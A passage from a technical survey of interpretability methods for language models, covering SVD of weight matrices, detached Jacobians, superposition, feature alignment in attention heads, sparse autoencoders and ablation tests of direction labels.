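Acharya and colleagues call this a dual geometry. The unembedding result is better supported than the activation result, because concept pairs differ clearly from random token pairs in all four models. Zero is the wrong baseline for the activation result. Random directions also score below zero, between −0.16 and −0.21 in nine Qwen models, because they spread their squared length evenly over the eigenvectors while the variance is concentrated in the first few.

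The effect is smaller and less regular against that baseline. In three of the 17 models (two from the Llama 3.2 family and OLMoE-1B-7B), concept directions reach half their squared length no further towards the low-variance end than random directions do. The subtraction may also contribute to the effect, since it cancels whatever two paired words share, including large components along high-variance directions. The researchers tried to rule this out by training probes, which involve no subtraction. But in Qwen2.5-3B the probe directions score −0.185, only slightly below the −0.175 of random directions, while the subtracted contrasts score −0.272. The other check used directions from sparse autoencoders, which score from −0.19 to −0.28 in Gemma and Llama models.

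The title's claim that "syntax shouts" rests partly on part-of-speech classifiers. In six of eight models, these classifiers scored 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points higher on the top tenth of the eigenvectors than on the bottom tenth. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, they scored slightly lower on the top tenth.

The main analysis covers only final-layer activations of single words without context, so it isn't a layer profile. The researchers leave open at what depth the two geometries diverge. Their analysis does make one fault of vocabulary readouts a greater concern. These readouts give extra weight to the unembedding's leading directions, so a concept that lies mostly in low-variance directions may contribute little to its own word list.

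### Fitting a linear map between neighbouring layers

Instead of decomposing the stream at each layer, one can decompose the step from one layer to the next. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, a preprint from October 2025, collected activations from 2,000 passages of Wikipedia and found the matrix T that best predicts a layer's output h′ from its input h:

h′ ≈ Th, after subtracting the averages of both

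Fu and colleagues then computed the SVD of T for every layer of four models. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the number of singular values above a threshold drops from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11. In RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, the count stays high throughout. They conclude that next-word prediction models compress information in their middle layers and expand it later.

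The size of that dip depends on the threshold. At layer 3 the count ranges from 64 to 507 across the eight thresholds tested, while the counts at the first two layers hardly change. The average count over all 12 layers is 561 in the main results but 392 at the default threshold in this check, which used a smaller sample. Another measure, the part of a layer's output that T can't predict, ranges from 9 to 38, even though the formula defines it as a proportion. If these values are percentages, the linear map fits the last layers much worse than the first.

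CAST doesn't label concepts. One of its tables assigns roles to GPT-2's layers, such as "semantic core" for layers 5 and 6, but these come from earlier research, not from the singular values. Someone could label the singular directions of T, because the input and output directions both lie in the activation space. But if h and h′ are the whole residual stream, T also includes everything the layer passes through unchanged. For a layer that adds nothing, T is the identity matrix, so every singular value is 1 and the singular directions are arbitrary. Predicting the change h′ − h instead gives T − I, which removes the unchanged part. In the six-layer example, T − I would have c as an output direction at layer 2 and nothing along c in later layers.

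### An exact linear map for one input

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a single-author paper for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, gives up generality to get an exact map. The nonlinear steps in many current models all have the form A(x)x, in which a coefficient that depends on the input multiplies the input. In normalisation the coefficient is one over the vector's size, in a gated feed-forward block it is the gate, and in attention it is the set of attention weights. Golden runs the model on one prompt, holds these coefficients at the values they took, and lets the software differentiate what remains. The resulting matrices J, together called the detached Jacobian, reproduce the model's final vector y from the token vectors x:

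y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_kx_k

The Swish function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a one-variable example of this. At x = 2, the coefficient 1/(1 + e⁻²) is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Holding the coefficient fixed gives the linear map 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2. Multiplying the ordinary derivative there, 1.09, by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. But the fixed map gives 2.64 at x = 3, where the true output is 2.86, and −1.76 at x = −2, where the true output is −0.24. Even very close to 2, its slope of 0.881 understates how fast the output changes.

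For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the reconstruction error was below one part in 10¹³. This accuracy requires linear layers without biases, so the method doesn't apply in this form to GPT-2. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few singular directions dominate each J. Their output sides translate to possible next words, including "most" and "first". Their input sides translate to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt.

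The same calculation works for the stream after any layer, which gives a set of readable directions at each depth for that prompt. A map from the token vectors to layer 20 includes the effects of all the earlier layers, so a concept written at layer 2 can appear in every later map. Golden also maps each attention or feed-forward block separately, which avoids this.

The exactness is limited evidence about how the model computes its output, because many matrices reproduce a single output. For a one-token prompt, yxᵀ/|x|² also turns x into y exactly, but it has just one singular direction, which reveals nothing about the model's internal steps. The detached Jacobian follows the model's own operations, but its directions depend on which factors are held fixed. For example, if a feed-forward gate opens only for legal text, the map includes the gate's value as a constant, so the input directions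 needn't show what made it open. Likewise, fixed attention weights show where a head attended but don't explain why it attended there.

Golden states that the map holds only at its own input, not at nearby inputs, and that every new prompt needs a new calculation. The directions for the Marin prompt are therefore evidence about that prompt alone. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, averages ordinary derivatives over 1,000 prompts and is exact for none of them.

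A layer profile of legal vocabulary would need detached Jacobians for many legal prompts and many non-legal prompts of similar length. The singular directions would differ from prompt to prompt, but a researcher with a legal direction c could compute |Jᵀc|²/|J|² for each block and compare the two groups' averages. Computing one Jacobian for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B. For 1,000 such prompts, this would take nearly three hours with one Jacobian per prompt, and up to three days with one at each of the model's 28 layers.

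## Whether singular directions match the features a model uses

A profile made from weights counts singular directions, so it is informative about the model only if those directions correspond to features. Superposition makes that correspondence doubtful, because features may overlap while singular directions are perpendicular. The model may also use many thousands of features, and a matrix has no more singular directions than its rank.

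### Two overlapping features

Suppose a matrix writes a legal feature f₁ = (1, 0) when it receives the input e₁, and a medical feature f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) when it receives e₂. The two inputs are at right angles, but the features have a cosine of 0.6. The matrix is

W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ

Its columns are the two features, and it writes either one cleanly. Its SVD looks quite different:

- s₁ = √1.6 = 1.265, v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), u₁ = (0.89, 0.45)
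- s₂ = √0.4 = 0.632, v₂ = (0.71, −0.71), u₂ = (0.45, −0.89)

The output directions are the sum and the difference of the features, rescaled to length 1, so neither is itself a feature. A vocabulary readout of the sum would mix legal and medical words. A readout of the difference would have legal words at one end and medical words at the other, so a labeller might mistake it for a pair of opposites like fire and ice, although nothing in the matrix makes law and medicine opposites.

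The mixing also affects counts. The legal feature has a cosine of 0.89 with u₁ and 0.45 with u₂, so a search with a threshold of 0.15 finds two legal directions, although the matrix has only one legal feature. Adding the squared cosines instead of counting matches again helps, because the total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which corresponds to one feature.

SVD does better when one feature dominates. If the matrix writes the legal feature three times as strongly as the medical feature, the leading output direction has a cosine of 0.998 with the legal feature. The other direction must be perpendicular to the leading one, so its cosine with the medical feature is only 0.77.

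When a reader of the 2022 post pointed out the limit on the number of directions, one of its authors agreed that SVD cannot recover more features than there are dimensions. He or she suggested that if a model packs similar features close together, a singular direction might still represent a useful average of them. In the example, u₁ is such an average, which would be good enough for a profile of broad subjects but not for one that has to distinguish law from medicine.

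### How training could align features and singular directions

The objection assumes that the features are fixed. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out that training shapes the features and the weights together, and argue that this can align the features with the singular vectors of an attention head's QK matrix.

They extended the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Their version had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. They then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular directions lined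 up with the two chosen features. These two features had also moved to right angles with the other 18, which now shared the remaining eight dimensions.

In a larger network, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features. Each pair had its own target score, from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the target scores.

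In a smaller run with four pairs, the singular directions and the features both moved, one pair at a time. The leading singular direction settled along the most important feature after about 1,500 training steps. The next direction kept moving until about step 4,000, after which its feature abruptly shifted as well.

Alignment held across changes to the number of features, the size of the head, the number of tokens and the balance between the two training goals. It failed when features had a frequency of 3.8 per cent or less, because the pairs then appeared too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of real text are rarer than that, though real models train for much longer.

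In all the runs with several pairs, the target scores differed from one another. Equal targets could produce nearly equal singular values, and then SVD would not determine the individual directions.

### What Theorem 1 says

The paper's Theorem 1 covers a head that needs to detect only one pair, a feature x in the attending token and a feature y in the attended token. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its singular directions are proportional to

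Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y

Here Σ_X is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the features that can occur in the attending token, and Σ_Y is the same for the attended token.

For the legal and medical features, applying the inverse to the legal feature gives Σ⁻¹f₁ = (1, −0.75). The dot product of this vector with the legal feature is 1, and with the medical feature it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the vector detects the legal feature and doesn't respond to the medical one. Its cosine with the legal feature is only 0.8, so a readout of the singular direction would describe the detector rather than the feature itself.

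The detector and the feature point in the same direction when the features spread evenly over the space, as the ten pairs of opposites do. Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so multiplying a vector by its inverse doesn't change the vector's direction.

The theorem also assumes that every token is a sum of features, that each feature occurs independently and with the same probability, that the head has at least two tokens to choose between, and that the features span the whole space. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where "plaintiff" and "court" tend to occur together.

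Another limitation is that the proof assumes the head is trained to match the attention of a target head whose matrix already has the rank-one form above, rather than a target of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The rank-one form is the closest a single matrix can come to that rule. The theorem shows that training recovers the target head, so the form of the singular directions comes largely from how the researchers defined the target.

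### Uneven features and crowded heads

Features in real models are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues measure unevenness on a scale where 0 means perfectly even and 10 means the most crowded direction has 11 times its even share. Theorem 2 limits the angle between a singular direction and a feature when the unevenness is below 0.5, but the limit is useful only below about 0.11. At 0.05, for example, it guarantees an angle under 16 degrees. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 small by using the directions found by sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for its features. They got values from 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that model.

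They therefore tested uneven features directly. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them to match the range measured in GPT-2, and trained only the head. For each relevant feature they took the best cosine with any singular direction, and the average stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range. A random direction in 10 dimensions has an average best cosine of about 0.61 with any set of ten perpendicular directions, so this match is weaker than it may appear. Multiplying each singular direction by Σ_X, which undoes the inverse in Theorem 1, improved the match considerably. But in a real model this correction requires an estimate of the features, and SVD was meant to provide that estimate.

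Theorem 3 addresses why the features become perpendicular, assuming that one pair of features has already aligned with the head and that training penalises overlap between features. If a second feature can move to a right angle without making the head's attention worse, it does so in the best solution. In the toy network, the penalty arises because the network has to recover the features, and overlapping features interfere with each other.

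A real model may have too few dimensions to make all its features perpendicular. The toy network has one head, while GPT-2 small has 144, each with up to 64 singular directions per side, for a total of up to 9,216 per side in a space of 768 dimensions. Features that matter to the same head might become perpendicular, but features that matter to different heads cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Franco and colleagues leave open how several heads would share the space.

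They also tried giving a head more pairs than it has dimensions. The pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own singular direction, while those with the lowest scores mostly shared the direction with the smallest singular value. If real heads behave the same way, labels for the leading directions are more trustworthy than labels for the last ones.

### Testing for alignment in real models

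Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular directions, so the test has to be indirect. An attention score is a sum with one term for each singular direction of the QK matrix. If a few features cause a head to attend to a token, and those features align with singular directions, a few terms should make up most of the score. If the features don't align, many terms should contribute. Franco and Crovella (2024) introduced this test on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*.

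The researchers used 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, and counted the rest. For example, if the terms are 12, 9, 3, 2, −1 and −4, the last four add up to zero and the first two make up the whole score of 21, so the count is two. In the model's attention heads, the count was typically 20 or fewer out of 64, and often 2 or 3. It was also small on 256 unrelated passages.

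The number of singular directions each head used fits what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one direction, while a head that helps the model avoid repeating "John" consistently used about six. A head that detects identical tokens used a broad range of directions, which makes sense if it has to compare everything about two tokens.

Small counts alone are weak evidence, because the counting rule can produce them by chance. Suppose the 64 terms were random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. If their total were one standard deviation of the total above zero, the four or five largest terms would be enough to match it. At two standard deviations, it would take about nine. A count of 20 is therefore no sign of alignment, but a count of 2 or 3 is better evidence, as is a head's tendency to use the same directions across prompts.

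In a later study with a proper control, Franco and colleagues tracked 12 attention heads in Pythia-160M over the course of training, using one prompt of the same kind. Earlier research had linked these heads to the task. Attention depends on differences between scores, so they decomposed the gap between the attended token's score and the average of the others. As training went on, fewer terms made up most of the gap, and by the end one to four directions typically accounted for it. When they randomly rotated the singular directions and left the singular values alone, the trend disappeared. So the concentration depends on the particular directions that SVD returns, and a few large singular values can't explain it.

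Averaging over 128 prompts in GPT-2 again gave small counts for most heads. Singular directions therefore probably have a special role in the heads tested. The results don't show that each direction is a single feature, since a head could use three directions together to detect one feature. The heads also come from one task, and some in Pythia showed much less concentration than others.

In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, so a profile of QK matrices that kept only the leading directions could miss the ones the head uses.

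### Why word lists fail for attention scores

The evidence that singular directions align with features is strongest for QK matrices, although Millidge and Black tried to interpret these matrices through the vocabulary without success. These results are compatible because a direction can be a feature without having a characteristic list of words.

A direction that represents "this name has appeared before" should be inactive at the first "John" in the prompt about Mary and John and active at the second. The two tokens are the same word, so no list of words can describe the difference. A direction for "the token just before this one" has the same problem. A direction may also be a detector of the kind in Theorem 1, which avoids other features and so points away from the words it detects.

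Franco and Crovella found meaning in singular directions by looking at tokens in context. For one head in layer 9 that copies names to the answer, they took the directions it used to recognise the right name and measured how strongly each token in the prompts lay along them. This cleanly separated names from other words. They did not study the meaning of directions systematically, so this example doesn't show how often the approach works. The same explanation fits Molina's success with QK directions only in layer 0, where the stream still carries little context.

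Later work still uses the input text to identify what heads respond to. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) looks for low-dimensional features with a provable causal effect on attention patterns, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) improves the method for tracing single prompts. A layer profile of QK directions should likewise take its labels from texts that activate each direction. Labels from the vocabulary would leave most directions unlabeled, so the profile would look empty regardless of what the heads were doing.

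### MLP and OV matrices

All three theorems concern QK matrices, but a profile of where a model writes a concept uses MLP-out or OV matrices, which add vectors to the residual stream. The proofs don't show that the vectors one matrix writes are perpendicular, and the matrix that writes legal and medical features is an example of what can happen when they aren't. A similar argument about detectors might hold on the input side of an OV matrix, but it would need its own proof.

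SVD has a further problem with MLP matrices, whose neurons already provide a meaningful set of directions. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Suppose MLP-in in GPT-2 medium had one neuron for each of 4,096 features of equal length, spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions. The rows of the matrix would be the feature directions. But W_inᵀW_in would be a multiple of the identity matrix, so all the singular values would be equal and SVD could return any set of perpendicular directions. The even spread that gives perfect alignment in Theorem 1 would therefore prevent SVD from identifying the features here. Real MLP matrices have unequal singular values, so they are a less extreme case.

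*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared neurons and singular directions on 12 linguistic concepts, such as plural nouns and adverbs. For each concept, Kearney recorded the stream at each point in the model for 5,000 tokens that had the concept and 5,000 that did not. He then looked for the direction in each set that best separated the two groups. Guessing would be right half the time. MLP-in neurons did best on most concepts.

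The table gives accuracy for one of the concepts, whether a token repeats an earlier token. The activations come from the stream just after each attention block.

| Layer | MLP-in neurons | Singular directions of MLP-in | Singular directions of the activations | Single coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| 5 | 94% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
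| 7 | 78% | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| 9 | 65% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| 11 | 63% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

The best neuron detects repeated tokens almost perfectly in the early layers and much less well in the late ones. The best singular direction does no better than a single coordinate of the residual stream, and its accuracy hardly changes with depth, so a profile built from singular directions would not have shown the early peak.

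The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because there are four times as many of them and so more chances of a match. With 5,000 test tokens, luck can't explain the difference between 60 and 94 per cent, but the gap is small for other concepts. For the third-to-last token of a sentence, the corresponding figures in layer 5 are 64 and 61 per cent. The test also covers only one direction at a time, whereas the singular directions of MLP-in can together represent any direction in the stream, including the one that detects repeats. Singular directions did better when Kearney looked only at what the attention block in layer 5 added to the stream, scoring 78 per cent against 88 for neurons. The thesis gives the model as GPT-2 medium, but its tables list 12 layers, the number in GPT-2 small.

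Decomposing MLP-in and MLP-out separately also loses the link between what a neuron reads and what it writes. Kearney found many neurons whose output direction was nearly the opposite of their input direction, which means they erase information from the residual stream. If one of these neurons read and erased a legal feature, SVD of MLP-out could find a legal direction, and a profile would show the layer writing legal vocabulary when the layer was removing it.

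### ROTATE

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron's label can also mix unrelated concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that needs no text data. It splits each neuron's weight vector into directions called vocabulary channels, which can overlap.

The method relies on kurtosis, which is high when a few scores stand out. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, earlier researchers had identified neurons that promote a single concept. The typical one had higher kurtosis in its vocabulary readout than 90 to 95 per cent of random neurons from the same layers. ROTATE therefore looks for directions with high kurtosis near each neuron:

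1. Start from the neuron's weight vector w and turn it into a new vector v, choosing the turn that makes the kurtosis of v's readout as high as possible. A penalty on the angle between v and w keeps the result close to the neuron.
2. Record v as a channel, and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later readouts.
3. Start again from w. In the experiments, ROTATE did this 50 times per vector.

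Without the exclusions, the search would return the same channel each time. Together, the 50 channels nearly reproduced the original vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

The researchers compared ROTATE with sparse autoencoders on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. A language model described each channel, and the researchers tested the descriptions for faithfulness and completeness. In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote texts that fitted the description and texts that did not, and a channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the completeness test, a judge had to pick the matching channel's description out of five for texts that strongly activated the neuron. For each test, the table gives the result of the better of two autoencoder versions.

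| Test and method | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness, autoencoder | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, autoencoder | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
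| Completeness, random baseline | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE outperformed the autoencoders in every layer, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison gave ROTATE an advantage because the autoencoders were trained to represent the residual stream rather than neurons, so Avrahamy and colleagues adapted them by picking the features that best matched each neuron's weights.

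The channels of a neuron also seem fairly independent. When the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output weights and had the model put the remaining vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often. Removing a different channel made them appear slightly more often.

These tests did not include singular directions, so they don't show whether ROTATE beats SVD. They included FastICA, an older algorithm that also searches for high kurtosis, and it performed no better than chance on Gemma. Looking for a few extreme scores is evidently not enough by itself.

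ROTATE has two drawbacks for a layer profile. First, at 50 channels per neuron, MLP-out in Gemma-2-2B would have about 460,000 channels per layer, compared with 2,304 singular directions, and many neurons would probably share similar channels. Second, ROTATE searches for directions with a clear vocabulary readout, so its results depend on the unembedding even more than an ordinary readout does. Avrahamy and colleagues report the largest gains in middle to late layers. A profile made from ROTATE channels would need the same search on random vectors from every layer.

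### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. It is trained to reproduce each activation as a sum of only a few of these directions, which can overlap and can outnumber the activation's dimensions. For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues used autoencoders with 24,576 directions for each layer's 768 dimensions.

This solves the problem in the law and medicine example, provided that the two subjects seldom occur together. Each output then needs only one dictionary entry if the dictionary contains f₁ and f₂, but two if it contains the singular directions u₁ and u₂. An autoencoder would therefore tend to learn the features, while SVD has to return their sum and difference.

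However, an autoencoder can learn a dictionary entry for a legal concept only if its training text contains enough legal material, and researchers have to train a separate one for every layer. Franco and colleagues add that autoencoders learn only from activations, not from weights. A dictionary, like any profile made from activations, therefore doesn't show which layer wrote a concept.

The two kinds of evidence can be combined by using a dictionary's entry for law, in place of a vector made from query words, to measure how strongly MLP-out in each layer can write along it. The entry comes from the model's own activations and doesn't have to be perpendicular to any other feature. Since the stream's coordinates drift with depth, the entry should come from a dictionary for the same layer or a nearby one. Matching entries between dictionaries then becomes a source of error, because the entries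 for law at layers 5 and 20 may cover different parts of the subject.

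## Testing a profile by changing the model

If a model's legal vocabulary depends on layers 15 to 20, removing the legal directions from those layers should make the model worse at producing legal words, and removing legal directions from other layers should have less effect. Testing this requires changing the model. The agency profile of GPT-2 medium was built without such a test, so its counts can't show whether the agent directions affect what the model writes about agents.

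### Removing one direction

Ablating a singular direction means subtracting its term from the matrix:

W′ = W − suvᵀ

For any input x, the output loses only s(v·x)u. The other terms keep their directions and singular values because singular directions are perpendicular.

If the researcher folded the normalisation weights γ into the matrix before the SVD, they must divide each coordinate of v by the matching coordinate of γ before subtracting the term from the original weights. To remove a term from an OV matrix, which models store as two factors, W_O and W_V, the researcher can replace W_O with (I − uuᵀ)W_O. This removes the term from the product because uᵀW_OV = svᵀ, but it also removes whatever the head's value bias adds along u.

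Subtracting the whole term can remove more than the concept. Suppose a direction writes about 16 units on ordinary text and 18 on legal text. Ablation removes all 18, although only 2 are specific to legal text, and later layers may malfunction without the 16 they usually receive. Adding back the ordinary-text average as a constant limits the removal to the difference of 2.

A researcher can measure the effect by taking a few hundred sentences whose next word is a legal term and recording how far that word's log probability falls. Repeating this on sentences whose next words are equally predictable but come from other subjects measures unrelated damage. The test words shouldn't come only from the direction's own readout, since Manvi and Tajreen found that readouts of early MLP-out directions barely predict which tokens those directions promote.

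### Choosing the comparisons

A fall in performance after removing a direction is not enough to show that the direction's label is right, because Staats and colleagues damaged BERT by removing whole groups of singular values without regard to the concepts they served. The simplest comparison is with neighbouring directions in the same matrix that have similar singular values but different labels. If removing a musical direction lowers performance on legal words as much as removing the legal direction does, the legal label doesn't explain the effect.

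Deleting random directions is a fair comparison only if it removes as much strength as deleting the singular directions. The earlier noise example used a random matrix with the shape of GPT-2 medium's MLP-out and raised 20 of its singular values to 10. Deleting one of the raised directions from that matrix removes a strength of 10, while deleting a random output direction removes about 1.9, so matching one raised direction in squared strength takes about 28 random directions. Matching the average change in the matrix's output on real text is better still, because a large singular value has little effect when inputs seldom point along v.

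Testing a profile also requires repeating the removal at every layer. The next table uses invented numbers for four layers. The matched directions match the legal ones in number and strength but have other labels.

| Layer | Legal directions removed | Fall in log probability of legal words | Fall after removing matched directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
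| 10 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Layer 22 has the largest raw effect, but almost any removal there does similar damage. After subtracting the control, layer 17 has the largest effect and layer 10 comes next. The profile therefore peaks at the right layer but ranks layer 22 too high. Without the control, a profile that rises with depth could pass the test because late removals leave fewer layers to repair the damage.

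A profile passes if the layers with more legal directions have larger differences. Over 24 layers, a rank correlation above about 0.34 would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers often resemble each other, so the real threshold is probably higher.

### The fire direction

Millidge and Black ran an early version of this test on a direction for fire in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. They gave the model a prompt whose obvious next word was "fire" and removed singular directions one at a time from one head's OV matrix. Removing the fire direction lowered the log probability of "fire" much more than removing the others did. Removing a direction they labelled "ice" raised that probability.

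The other directions in the head serve as controls, so the result is good evidence that the fire label describes something the direction does. However, the test covered only one word in one head and did not compare layer 22 with any other layer, so it does not support a claim about where the model stores its knowledge of fire.

Removing one direction also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose "fire" has a probability of 60 per cent and the next most likely word has 10 per cent. Lowering the score for "fire" by 0.5 reduces its probability to 48 per cent, but "fire" remains the model's first choice by a wide margin.

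Millidge and Black also recomputed the SVD after deleting a direction for writing and found the head's other directions intact. That result follows from the algebra, so it confirms only that they did the subtraction correctly. One reader asked about removing every interpretable direction, or every uninterpretable one. Millidge and Black had not tried either, and expected both to do too much damage.

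### Circuits made of directions

A single removal can't show which directions are enough for a task. *Beyond Components* addresses this by learning a mask for every singular direction in GPT-2 small. Each mask value m lies between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, it blends the term's normal input x with x′, the input from a similar prompt that has a different answer:

output of the term = s(v·(mx + (1 − m)x′))u

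At m = 1 the direction works normally, and at m = 0 it receives only misleading information. Training keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original's while penalising the sum of the masks. The method scales QK directions without adding the second input, because blending two inputs there could produce misleading attention scores.

The three tasks are to choose the right name in sentences about Mary and John, to choose a pronoun after "So David is a really great friend, isn't", and to complete a year so that it is later than one already given.

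| Task | Directions masked out | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 75% / 77% | 86% |
| Years | 95.2% | not given | 33% |

Performance holds up best on the pronoun task. Exact match is low for years partly because it is a harsh measure when many years can be correct, but the score is still hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the impact as minimal. The published percentages also imply that many directions remain, about 3,200 for names and 1,200 for pronouns, or roughly 100 per layer for pronouns.

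Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found that they would have misidentified some of the pronoun directions from word lists alone. The table shows how much each direction writes after prompts about men and about women, calculated as its singular value times the average strength of its input. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Direction | Top tokens | Mask | Written for "he" prompts | Written for "she" prompts |
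|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second | His, his, He | 1.00 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Layer 10, head 9, leading | her, she, She | 1.00 | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| Layer 11, head 8, seventh | his, His, him | 1.00 | 0.9 | −2.7 |
| Layer 11, head 7, leading | herself, Her, her | 0.00001 | 16.7 | 17.1 |

The direction in layer 11, head 7 has a clear feminine word list and by far the largest singular value of the four, but it writes almost the same amount for prompts about men and women, so it contributes almost nothing to choosing between "he" and "she". A profile of feminine words would still count it, and a profile weighted by squared singular values would give it nearly six times the weight of the direction in layer 10. Deleting it might also disrupt the model, because that would remove about 17 units from both kinds of prompt.

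In the next experiment, the researchers replaced each gender direction's input strength with its average for the opposite gender, then multiplied the directions' singular values by different factors. The table shows the share of "he" predictions that became "she", or the reverse.

| Directions swapped | Original prediction | Normal strength | Doubled | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender directions | he | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
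| All gender directions | she | 4.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
| Masculine only | he | 8.9% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Feminine only | she | 2.8% | 12.3% | 99.1% |

The results at normal strength are the most relevant to how the model works. They support the view that these directions are important for predicting "he" and less important for predicting "she". The paper's claim of perfect control depends on amplification. At 20 times normal strength, the average score difference for "he" prompts moves from 2.5 in favour of "he" to 42 in favour of "she", which is far outside the model's usual range.

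Counting changed predictions can also hide a partial effect. Swapping all the directions moves the average score difference on "he" prompts by 3.6. Swapping only the masculine directions moves it by 1.9, more than half as much, but changes only 8.9 per cent of predictions, because "he" still scores higher than "she" on most of the prompts.

The experiment changed directions from several layers together, so its results can't be used to rank those layers in a profile. It also had no comparison with equally large changes along directions unrelated to gender.

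### Direct effects and messages to later layers

The pronoun experiment changed the residual stream after the last layer had run, so it measured the directions' direct effect on token scores but not how later layers would respond to an earlier change.

A reader of the 2022 post had proposed a similar separation for fire. The idea was to remove all fire directions only from the path that leads straight to the output, and then measure accuracy on sentences that end in "fire". Ignoring the final normalisation, a term's direct contribution to a token with unembedding row w is

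s(v·x)(w·u)

If s is 5, v·x is 2 and w·u is 0.3, the term directly adds 3 to that token's score. Comparing this with the total effect of removing the term shows how later layers change the effect. If the score falls by only 1 when the term is removed, later layers have offset the other 2.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* introduces Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures the direct causal contribution of individual rank-one terms in MLP matrices, which Xue and Andrzejak call detector–effector units. They report that it finds the dominant pathways across the GPT-2 family with orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train an auxiliary network. This measure could rank layers by what their directions contribute on legal text, but it would understate the importance of an early layer whose legal directions mainly serve as input to later layers.

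*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) showed, according to *Beyond Components*, that attention heads communicate along specific singular directions in the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues also used this mechanism to improve a model's recall of items from a list, which is evidence that the directions affect its behaviour.

The strength of a connection between two heads depends on how closely the first head's output direction matches the second head's input direction. If the first head writes 10 units along u, and the second head's input direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u, the second head reads 6 units, ignoring normalisation. To test the connection alone, a researcher can subtract the 10 units from the second head's input and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. A legal direction that affects the output only through this connection would still count as writing legal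 information, even if its vocabulary readout were meaningless.

### Editing directions in CLIP

Edits can also test labels at a larger scale. *From Weights to Concepts* changes attention heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, using the phrases that SITH assigned to each output direction. The first test used Waterbirds, a set of images showing birds against backgrounds where they don't normally live. A model that relies on the background will often misidentify the bird. A language model picked the directions whose phrases concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero.

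| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The gain of 23 percentage points for the worst group is strong evidence that the background labels describe something the model uses. Removing the same number of random directions, though not necessarily of the same strength, slightly reduced accuracy, so the gain doesn't come from removing directions in general. Removing whole heads selected by an earlier activation-based method worked nearly as well, so selecting individual directions added only a little here.

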